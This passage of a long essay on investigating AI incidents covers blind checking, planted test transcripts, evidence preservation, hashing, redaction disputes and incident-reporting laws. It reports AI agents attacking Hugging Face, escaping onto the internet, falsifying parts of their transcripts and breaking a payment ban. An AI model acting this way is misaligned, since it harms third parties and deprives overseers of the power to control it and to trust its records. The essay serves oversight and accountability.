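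Wrong exclusions were harder to catch because examiners tended to make them on the same pairs. Examiners made wrong exclusions on 5.3% of matching pairs, where the total includes pairs whose crime scene print the examiner considered useless. If the errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair about 0.3% of the time (5.3% × 5.3%). Ulery and colleagues used the examiners' answers to estimate the actual rate at 0.85%. A blind second examiner would therefore catch about 84 of every 100 wrong exclusions, instead of 95.

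Professional guidelines required laboratories to verify matches but made verifying exclusions optional, so laboratories checked least for the more common error, false exclusions. This makes some sense in criminal cases, but AI investigators have more reason to worry about missed faults, so they should also recheck passages in which the first reader found nothing wrong. Including these passages also helps keep the check blind, because a checker who receives only passages with reported faults knows what the first reader concluded.

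### Why errors coincide

Sometimes the evidence itself misleads people. One distorted print in the 2011 study led 15 of 18 examiners to exclude the right finger. Shared training and tools can have the same effect. In the example above, suppose that a quarter of the first examiner's errors come from a rule that she and the blind checker both learned on the same course. The checker misses all of those errors and one in ten of the rest:

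2% × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.65%

This is more than three times the 0.2% that remained when the checker missed one error in ten of every kind. Adding more checkers from the same course could not bring the figure below 0.5%, because they would all miss the same quarter of the errors.

Rechecking one's own work is even less effective. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery's team retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated none of their four false matches but 30% of their wrong exclusions. Based on the 2011 estimate, a different examiner would have repeated about 16% of those exclusions. The comparison is rough, partly because the retested examiners had made more wrong exclusions than the others.

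### Houston's disguised tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind proficiency testing in September 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that do casework, creates the tests. Hundl and colleagues write that staff invent a suspect with an online name generator, pick a Houston address from a map and obtain a case number through the police records system. They buy blood with a known alcohol content, and they use drugs that the police were going to destroy. For fingerprint tests, volunteers from the laboratory leave prints, and the local database holds their real prints under false names. Several police officers let the division submit requests in their names, and the division tells them about each test in case an analyst contacts them with a question.

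By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 samples and analysts had completed 901. These totals include the blind firearms verifications, which the examiners knew about. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 completed tests, or about 6%. Clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer, which led staff to start writing with the wrong hand, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun before.

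Analysts who spot a test receive a Starbucks gift card, and those who guess wrong pay a dollar. These incentives make analysts more alert to tests, which is a disadvantage, but the laboratory learns which disguises need improving.

The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. One result was surprising because the quality division had accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. The tests did expose some weak procedures. One analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone, so the laboratory rewrote its instructions. In another test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination, so the laboratory added a third check. An ordinary proficiency test would probably not have revealed this mistake, because it does not follow evidence through the whole laboratory.

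However, a satisfactory result was not always a correct answer. In the firearms tests, Neuman and colleagues found no false matches and no false eliminations (wrong findings that two items came from different guns). But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40% of all comparisons, and in 74% of those where the items did come from different guns. The laboratory had deliberately chosen difficult items, and "inconclusive" can be the right response to a badly damaged bullet. Even so, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would also have made no false matches or false eliminations.

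The fingerprint tests had a similar limitation. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) examined 376 prints from 144 blind cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they did make other errors. When the right person was in the database, only 41.7% of searches included that person in the list of candidates.

Most laboratories do not test blind, and Brooks suggests that the reasons may include cost, staffing and doubts about the benefit. Supplies for Houston's toxicology tests cost about $29,000 in 2018, while those for all the other sections together cost about $1,100. The programme also needs the equivalent of at least two full-time staff. The laboratory's goal for 2025 was about 350 tests, according to Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). Examiners do not seem to resent such programmes. Gardner and Neuman surveyed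 338 fingerprint examiners for *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* (2023), and those whose laboratories tested blind viewed it more favourably than the others did. However, laboratories with willing staff may be more likely to start blind testing.

### What a clean record proves

A laboratory that makes no errors in its tests may still make errors in its casework. A laboratory with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and one with a higher error rate has a smaller chance. If a laboratory passes all 300, statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is no higher than about 1%. After only 20 clean tests, the limit is about 14%.

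Applied to Houston's tests up to the end of 2018, leaving out those that analysts recognised, the method gives very different limits for different sections:

| Type of work | Unrecognised tests | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 368 | 0.8% |
| Drugs | 253 | 1.2% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 106 | 2.8% |
| Firearms | 22 | 13% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 17% |
| Audio and video | 4 | 53% |

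An error here is a result the laboratory would have judged unsatisfactory. Combining all the sections would bring the limit below 0.4%, but about three quarters of those tests involved blood or drugs, so the combined figure would be almost useless for judging the video work.

The number of tests can also be misleading when each test includes several judgments. The 51 firearms cases produced 570 determinations, but only 143 of them compared items from different guns, where a false match is possible. This puts the upper limit on the false match rate at about 2%, rather than the 0.5% obtained by counting all 570. Even 2% is probably too low, because comparisons within a case often involve the same items and examiner, so their errors may coincide.

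### Rival laboratories

Roger Koppl, the economist who criticised conviction fees, wants some evidence to go to a rival laboratory as well as the usual one. In *Reducing Error Rates*, Koppl compares this to keeping a spare tyre in the car. A laboratory that knows a competitor may examine the same evidence has more reason to be careful, and the competitor has a reason to report the first laboratory's mistakes. In *Breaking Up the Forensics Monopoly*, Koppl draws on James Madison for this argument, who wanted public officials with opposing interests to keep each other honest.

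Koppl also argues that the extra examinations would save money. He estimates that imprisoning a wrongly convicted person costs about 1,000 times as much as a fingerprint examination, so a second examination would pay for itself if it had more than a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a wrongful imprisonment. In *What's Wrong With CSI*, Koppl (2008) puts the break-even point at a false match rate of 0.115%.

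The examiners in Ulery's 2011 study made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons, or 0.147%, only slightly above that point. But the non-matching pairs they compared were unusually difficult, and ordinary verification would have caught some of the errors. Some false matches also never lead to a conviction. Koppl's savings are therefore doubtful for fingerprints, though more plausible for less reliable methods. Even without savings, keeping innocent people out of prison would be worth some expense.

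Other writers on forensic reform have raised concerns that apply to his plan, though not in direct reply to it. Gabel (2014), in *Realizing Reliability in Forensic Science from the Ground Up*, prefers to build on existing institutions because she thinks an entirely new system would be unaffordable. According to a State Bar of Michigan article, laboratories cannot keep talented scientists for long if they give them low-value work. Re-examining thousands of clear fingerprints could easily become such work. Competition can also push prices too low to sustain the laboratories, as it did in England.

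Koppl later put more emphasis on giving defendants a right to their own forensic expert, which he called the "lynchpin reform" in Grits for Breakfast's *Author reacts to forensics post* (2008). This could be cheaper than routine duplication, because only evidence that a defendant wanted to challenge would need a second examination. The equivalent in the invoice case would be to let the wholesaler's own expert read the transcript. A rival developer would have more expertise, but also a commercial interest in the findings and in any trade secrets it saw.

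### Two teams and unrelated models

Two teams could check each other's work without repeating a whole AI investigation. They could read the same sample of passages separately and record their answers before discussing them. The sample should include passages that the first team found harmless.

A second team should request its own data, or at least draw its own random sample from the complete records, so that the two teams don't rely on the same selection of evidence. If a second team had worked from the transcripts supplied on the first two visits to OpenAI, it would have missed the same events as the first, however carefully it worked.

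When investigators use AI readers, checking the work with a second copy of the same model is rather like asking an examiner to recheck her own work. A model from another developer is a better choice, but it may have some of the same weaknesses because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

Investigators can measure how often two models miss the same rule violations by giving both models transcripts with known answers. Suppose each model misses 10% of the violations. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same violation 1% of the time. If both miss it 5% of the time, the second model is catching only half of what the first one missed. Ulery's team made the same comparison with fingerprint examiners.

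Some transcripts are too sensitive to send to a second organisation, and a developer is unlikely to want them on a competitor's servers. Investigators could instead run a model that anyone can download on an isolated computer in the developer's offices. This model might be less accurate, but investigators could measure the difference using the transcripts with known answers.

Human checkers could work in the same offices, so that no copy of the evidence had to leave the building. One person could recheck 60 passages in about 20 hours. More people would still see the material, which would increase the risk of a leak. If the developer refused to admit a second team, the report should at least make clear that nobody had repeated the first team's reading.

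### Planted transcripts

Planting a test case should be easier with transcripts than with physical evidence. Ulery and colleagues noted that laboratories could insert test data into fully electronic casework, whereas physical evidence might make this impractical. A case manager who does not work for the developer could take a real transcript from an old run and change a few lines. In one version of the invoice case, the agent would write that the ban covers the payment and then make the payment anyway. In another, the agent would receive a message from the software that an administrator had lifted the ban. Only the first version would meet the team's written definition of a knowing breach.

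Readers would soon notice a careless forgery. Timestamps have to agree, file names have to look familiar, and agents on a message board have to use its slang. AI readers may also suspect a test and read more carefully than usual. The case manager could ask all readers to report passages that look planted, as Houston does, and use their reasons to improve the disguise. She would also have to keep a list of the planted transcripts and remove them before anyone counted the results. Otherwise, the report could include false accusations against the developer's model.

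Major incidents are too rare to provide many tests of human readers. If 5% of a reader's 100 passages were plants, she would see only five, and a perfect score would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 45%. To lower that limit to 1%, she would have to read 300 plants, which would take 100 hours. A permanent team could spread these over several years, using transcripts from minor incidents and near misses between major ones. AI readers can process 300 more transcripts far more quickly, so investigators could test AI readers during every inquiry.

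When Anthropic widened the search of its own records, the four incidents it already knew about served by accident as a small test of this kind. The search found all four, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the wider search also knew about these incidents, which made them easier to find than unknown ones. Anthropic could have planted a few hundred altered transcripts and measured how many the search caught.

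### Random re-analysis

Random re-analysis means repeating a randomly chosen part of the finished work, as the inspectors in Gujarat did with the auditors' pollution readings. Readers who know that somebody may recheck any passage have a reason to read every passage carefully.

Suppose the first team finds nothing wrong in 1,200 transcripts. A second team rereads 60 of them, chosen at random, and also finds nothing. The investigators can then be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the 1,200, or roughly 60 transcripts, contain a fault the second team would have recognised. This limit is useful if they want to know whether a behaviour was common.

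Random sampling is much less useful for finding very rare events. The first pass of Anthropic's search set aside about 472 million transcripts. Even if a random sample of 300 contained nothing serious, 1% of the transcripts set aside, or about 4.7 million, still could. Planted transcripts would test that search better, because investigators would not have to wait for a rare event to turn up in the sample.

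Neither method can establish what an agent intended in a real incident. Researchers could train a model to break rules for a known reason and plant its transcripts among real ones, but a motive created by deliberate training might be easier to recognise than one that developed by accident. For the real transcripts, investigators can measure only how often readers agree, and readers who learned the same method may make the same mistake. Investigators should record "cannot tell" as a separate answer, so that readers cannot improve their records by avoiding difficult judgments.

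AI incident investigators should publish their disagreements instead of just talking until everyone agrees. In one of Houston's firearms tests, the first examiner called a pair of bullets inconclusive and the second called them a match. After discussing the distorted marks, they settled on inconclusive, which their manager considered appropriate. The bullets had come from the same gun, so the second examiner's original conclusion was correct, but the agreed answer omitted it.

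## Who holds the evidence and who may publish

A second team can check the first team's work only if it can see the same records. After an AI incident, those records are usually on the developer's servers, so the developer decides what investigators see and, under many agreements, what they may publish. Crime laboratories have the same problem with samples and worksheets. Massachusetts prosecutors told courts that Sonja Farak had been misusing drugs for only about six months, but they held worksheets that contradicted this.

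### What an incident leaves behind

The invoice case would leave six main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of commands and replies | Which files the agent searched and which invoices it paid | An agent with enough access may alter it |
| Written reasoning | Whether the agent mentioned the ban before paying | It may not match the process that led to the payments |
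| Infrastructure logs, which servers and networks keep | When the agent logged in, and whether the transcript is accurate | The company may not have kept them |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Whether the model does the same thing again | A rerun also needs the original settings and tools |
| Training data and records | Whether training rewarded finished tasks too heavily | They are enormous and rarely leave the developer |
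| Staff messages | Whether anyone had already seen agents ignore a ban | People can delete them, or talk in person instead |

Investigators need several kinds of evidence because each can expose gaps in another. If the transcript shows eleven payments and the bank's records show twelve, the transcript is incomplete, and rereading it would not reveal the missing payment.

This evidence can last for years or disappear within seconds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it in nine layers by how quickly it disappears, adapting a rule from ordinary computer forensics. The working memory of the chips that run the model goes first, since the next request may overwrite it. It is followed by the full text the model was processing, the data travelling between the model and its tools, and the memory of the host computer. Server logs, the document stores a model can search and the saved records of an agent's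 actions last longer, if the company kept them. The weights and the training data last longest.

An investigator should therefore copy the short-lived evidence first, even if she expects to learn more from the training data. The first few layers are usually lost unless the company was already recording them when the incident happened. The weights and training data last longer and are often the best guide to the cause, but they usually stay with the developer. The wholesaler could save its software logs the same afternoon and still have no way to find out what the agent had learned in training.

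### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by how much access the investigator has. With white-box access, she has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. With grey-box access, she has the logs, prompts and transcripts from where the model was used, but not the model itself. A company that uses another firm's model is usually in this position. With black-box access, she sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and when they occurred.

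In the invented case of the fraudulent financial product, the developer has white-box access and traces the assistant's behaviour to poisoned training examples, a high-confidence conclusion. The financial firm has grey-box access. It shows that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its payment checks ran as intended, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has black-box access and can show that the assistant misbehaved systematically, but can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in what people fed it. It also learns that the developer has since updated the model, so it may be testing the wrong version.

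Real white-box evidence is often less decisive than in this example. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. Anthropic had full access to its own models but did not find a definitive root cause for their biased reasoning.

Their ratings also measure only how much the evidence can support, not who interprets it. The developer in their example has the best evidence and the strongest reason to favor the explanation that an outsider poisoned its data. A regulator that wanted both good evidence and impartial interpretation would have to give independent investigators white-box access, or at least have them repeat the developer's main tests.

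Investigators often get access to some of the evidence but not all of it. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' raw reasoning, which developers seldom show to outsiders, but not to the model that produced most of it.

### How OpenAI's searches shaped the findings

OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". These included mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, the weaknesses the agents had exploited, and the address of the message board. OpenAI explained this only on the second visit, and a list of search terms does not show how the company combined them or narrowed the results.

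For the third visit, OpenAI searched only for the address of the message board. This search found 1,196 transcripts, more than four times as many as before, with 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The second search was safer because it selected agents by where they had been, regardless of what they did there, while a search for suspicious acts can find only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of.

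The investigators then estimated how complete the new set was:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted on the board between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
2. For each message, they looked through their transcripts for the action that had written it.
3. They used the share they could trace as an estimate of how much of the board's activity came from agents in their set.

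The team concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, partly because the system sometimes reset an agent's workspace to an earlier state and wiped its recent record. Allowing for these gaps, the team estimated that it had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

A sample of 100 is large enough for this purpose. If the team had traced all 100 messages, it could have been 95% confident that its set covered at least 97% of all messages. The test on the second visit was much smaller but still useful. The team traced three of 15 messages, which is consistent with a true share between about 4% and 48%, so most of the activity was probably missing from its set.

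The test can't detect anything missing from both the transcripts and the board, such as files that agents shared through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the forbidden messages on its own internal service. The investigators thought this estimate was about right but did not check it carefully.

Complete records may also be inaccurate. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough control of the system to edit or delete messages fairly easily. The investigators saw agents try this earlier and fail, but they had no transcripts from after 13 July, when the agreed period ended.

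The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it did not have the time or computing power to reconstruct them. The team estimated the times and tested its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. This was a sensible check, but it relied on OpenAI for both the transcripts and the exact times.

### Protecting the records

A preservation order forbids a company to delete or alter specified evidence. For an AI incident, it should cover all six kinds of evidence in the table, reach back well before the first known misbehaviour, and suspend automatic deletion. Storage is a weak objection to such an order, because all 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts would take up only about 50 gigabytes if they averaged ten million tokens each, and that fits on a memory stick. Privacy is a more serious objection. In 2025 an American court hearing the New York Times'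 copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI objected on behalf of its users. An order could affect millions of customers if it covered a public chatbot, but would affect few if it covered a closed test.

An order also takes time, and until 20 July nobody at OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. Developers therefore need to protect records routinely, before they know which ones will matter.

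#### Sealing a transcript

Developers could use cryptographic hashes to let investigators check whether transcripts have been altered. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound method it is practically impossible to find another file with the same hash. The developer could hash each transcript when the run ends and send the hash to an outside body. This would not expose trade secrets, because the hash doesn't reveal the transcript's contents. An investigator who later received the transcript could recompute the hash and see whether it matched.

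A company with hundreds of millions of transcripts could deposit a single hash covering all of them, along with the total number of transcripts. To produce that hash, it would number the transcripts, combine their hashes in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one remained. The investigator could then pick a number at random, and the company would have to produce the matching file or admit that it was missing. For a collection the size of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, about 29 intermediate hashes would prove that the file belonged to the original set. This method would have removed most of the doubt about how OpenAI chose its first transcripts, because the investigators could have drawn their own sample.

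A hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody hashed it. If an agent falsifies part of its transcript during the run, a hash taken afterwards will match the false version. Agents must therefore be unable to tamper with the tools that record what they do. METR argued in October 2026 that these tools should be protected like other security-critical systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

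#### Leaving a copy with someone else

The developer could also give a sealed copy of the evidence to an outside custodian, so that the developer could not delete or withhold the only copy. But this would create a new target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models. In May it found attackers probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A custodian holding weights and transcripts from several developers would attract far more capable attackers.

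To reduce this risk, the custodian could encrypt the evidence and split the key with the developer and a court, so that any two of them could decrypt it together. This would prevent the custodian from leaking the evidence alone or the developer from blocking access alone. The system should record every access automatically, because Annie Dookhan took 90 drug samples from an evidence room without signing for them.

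#### A frozen copy of the model

Investigators also need a copy of the model as it was during the incident. Encrypting the model, as OpenAI did, is safer than leaving it in use and, unlike deleting it, allows someone to restore it later. An investigator could then run it in a facility with no internet connection.

The weights alone are not enough to reconstruct an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide "model version attestation", a dated record that outsiders can verify and that links a behaviour to the exact model, settings and documents in use at the time. Even with a perfect copy, the same instructions can produce different actions. If the agent in the invoice case would make forbidden payments in 30% of runs, one rerun would probably show nothing wrong, while ten would have a 97% chance of showing at least one forbidden payment.

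### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

An investigator who obtains all this evidence may still be unable to publish it. This happened to METR in autumn 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study was not an incident investigation, but the same publication terms could easily apply to one.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

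METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with the terms for redaction and disclosure. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help rival developers move faster.

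METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The evidence that remained was much less conclusive. It centred on an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimated was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other versions of the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A sceptical reader could conclude from these figures that progress had sped up only modestly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. He also pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop progress from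 accelerating further.

METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its staff may well have chosen the right one, but a second team should check this kind of judgment, and none was able to.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing details that would help other companies go faster could make the danger worse. Anthropic also left the alarming conclusion in place and later broadly agreed with it, so it can hardly have been trying to hide the result. But the same reason could justify redacting almost any fact about training, including the root cause of an incident.

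#### METR's policy and Anthropic's October terms

METR had published a policy in October setting out its right to disclose redactions, and had already included similar statements in earlier reports. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four participating companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but "had no editorial control", according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

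The same redaction right can therefore produce very different reports, because only the company's restraint protects readers. On the day it published the heavily redacted assessment, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had the same right over that document, but METR could describe all the important redactions in the text.

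Anthropic announced narrower terms on 15 October, when it gave METR employee-like access. Сизов (2026) described them on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

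These terms are clearly better than the ones printed on the November assessment, perhaps because work on that assessment began two months before the announcement. The review of Anthropic's four incidents may not benefit from the new terms either, since Anthropic and METR agreed on it before October.

#### The request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full text. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White called the missing information highly commercially sensitive and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

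Byrne replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right that these are different things. Anthropic's stated reason is about what rival developers would learn, and they would learn nothing from a copy that stayed secret. But every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and members of Parliament would need to show the evidence to technical advisers to judge it. A reading room at Anthropic's offices, with no copies leaving the building, might have been a reasonable first offer. The exchange also shows why METR's disclosure policy is valuable, since the committee might not have known there was anything to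 ask for if METR had been obliged to keep quiet about the redactions.

### Who should decide what to remove

Developers and investigators can divide the decision in several ways:

| Arrangement | Who decides | What readers learn about missing material |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | The developer | Nothing, and perhaps not even that a report exists |
| Redaction right | The developer | Possibly nothing |
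| Disclosed redaction | The developer | That it is missing, and whether the conclusions depend on it |
| Neutral review | Someone with no stake in the findings | That an outsider considered each removal justified |

A developer's veto over publication suppresses individual reports and distorts the public record as a whole. Suppose outsiders investigate ten incidents and find serious faults in five, and developers block four of those five reports. The public sees six reports, one of which describes a serious fault. The rate of serious faults appears to be 17% when it is really 50%, even though every published report is accurate.

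An unlimited redaction right can come close to a veto, because almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public. Limiting redactions to fixed categories is an improvement, but developers can interpret those categories broadly. If a developer's own investigators work for its lawyers, as CrowdStrike did for OpenAI's lawyers, much of what they find may count as legally privileged. A contract could prevent this by stating that transcripts, logs and other original records never become privileged just because a lawyer has handled them.

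Disclosing redactions makes it more embarrassing for a developer to remove too much and warns readers to be careful. But readers still can't judge the evidence themselves, so they have to trust the investigator. That may be acceptable for a group with METR's record, but it would be a poor general rule when developers can choose their investigators.

A neutral reviewer would read the full report beside the redacted one and decide whether to allow each removal. Judges do something similar when they read disputed documents in private before ruling on whether a party to a lawsuit may withhold them. METR has done part of this job for Anthropic's reports about itself. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions a version of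 a later report that includes five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version.

Outsiders who have seen the private material can correct the public version without revealing secrets. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

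METR could not neutrally review its own reports, however, and few others have the technical knowledge, secure offices and lack of ties to rival developers that the job requires. A small permanent panel might be enough, since it would only have to read the disputed passages. The panel should keep a working attack method out of the report at least until everyone at risk has fixed the weakness. Training methods lose their commercial value as competitors catch up, so the panel could release passages about them after a year unless the developer showed that they were still sensitive.

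The panel could also require a summary in place of a deleted passage. In the invoice case, it might let the developer remove details of how it scored the agent in training, but require the report to state that the agent had earned full marks for finished tasks even when it broke its instructions.

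## Who can compel an investigation

Anthropic could decline to show Liam Byrne the full METR assessment because he had only asked for it, and OpenAI could have turned the METR team away. Some officials can now do more than ask, but their powers differ greatly. A duty to report requires a developer to tell an authority that an incident has happened. A duty to be audited requires it to let outsiders check its safety measures on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A power to investigate lets officials demand documents and testimony about a particular incident and go to court if the developer refuses.

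In the invoice case, a state office would learn from a report that an agent had made forbidden payments. Months later, an audit might show that the developer had skipped one of its own tests. Only an investigator with legal powers could compel the developer to show how training had rewarded the agent for finishing tasks.

### Reporting and auditing laws

| Law | What it does | Start |
|---|---|---|
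| California SB 53 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must undergo a yearly independent audit | 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state approves independent evaluators, but developers need not hire one | By 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers must report serious incidents, and the European Commission can demand documents and test models | Enforceable since August 2026 |

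SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The attack on Hugging Face may not have been reportable under this law. It injured nobody, so it could qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Agents did falsify parts of their transcripts, and ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. But lawyers could dispute whether cheating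 on a benchmark materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer alone makes the initial decision about whether the incident is reportable.

Shorter deadlines would not have helped much either, because OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after it linked its agents to the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline would have run out on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. An earlier warning would have required a report in May, when agents first got onto the internet and an internal team noticed. A law would have required that report only if it counted escapes that harm nobody as incidents, so the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline.

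Audits may catch problems that reports miss, such as a habit of letting tests continue after an alarm. But the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, and SB 813 creates no duty to be audited. Kalkar and colleagues note that a companion law, AB 1405, makes AI auditors register with California by 2029. California will therefore have approved evaluators and registered auditors without requiring any developer to use them. Connecticut is also piloting the use of up to five state-selected evaluators.

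An auditor is also a poor substitute for an investigator, because an auditor checks whether the developer followed its safety plan, but an incident may show that the plan itself was wrong.

### The European Commission's powers

European law goes further than any American law. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

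The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale in Europe. A developer that withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The right to test the model is especially useful because the METR team could not rerun the Hugging Face incident.

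Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue, plausibly, that the incidents fall under the AI Act's exemption for research and testing on a model before its release. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The argument is weaker for the rest, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant its test to stay inside one. If the lawyers are right, the most powerful investigator of AI incidents has no authority over the models most likely to cause them, since developers usually test a model's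 most dangerous abilities before they release it.

The Commission is also the regulator. It helped produce the code of practice and decides how to enforce the law, so it would have to examine its own work if it investigated whether those rules were adequate.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Under the bill, developers of designated models would report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Rep. Moran's office says they would file an initial report and add to it as they learned more. According to PolicyRisk (2026), which summarises legislation, the Secretary could investigate, issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence or testify) and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day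 counting as another violation.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Developers would have 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if it harmed nobody, which would close the gap in California's definition. Licensed organisations would also regularly assess the largest developers. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill gives the Secretary no power to subpoena records that would show why an incident happened or whether a suspension was necessary.

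The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would not override state consumer-protection laws, which some attorneys general have used to demand documents from OpenAI.

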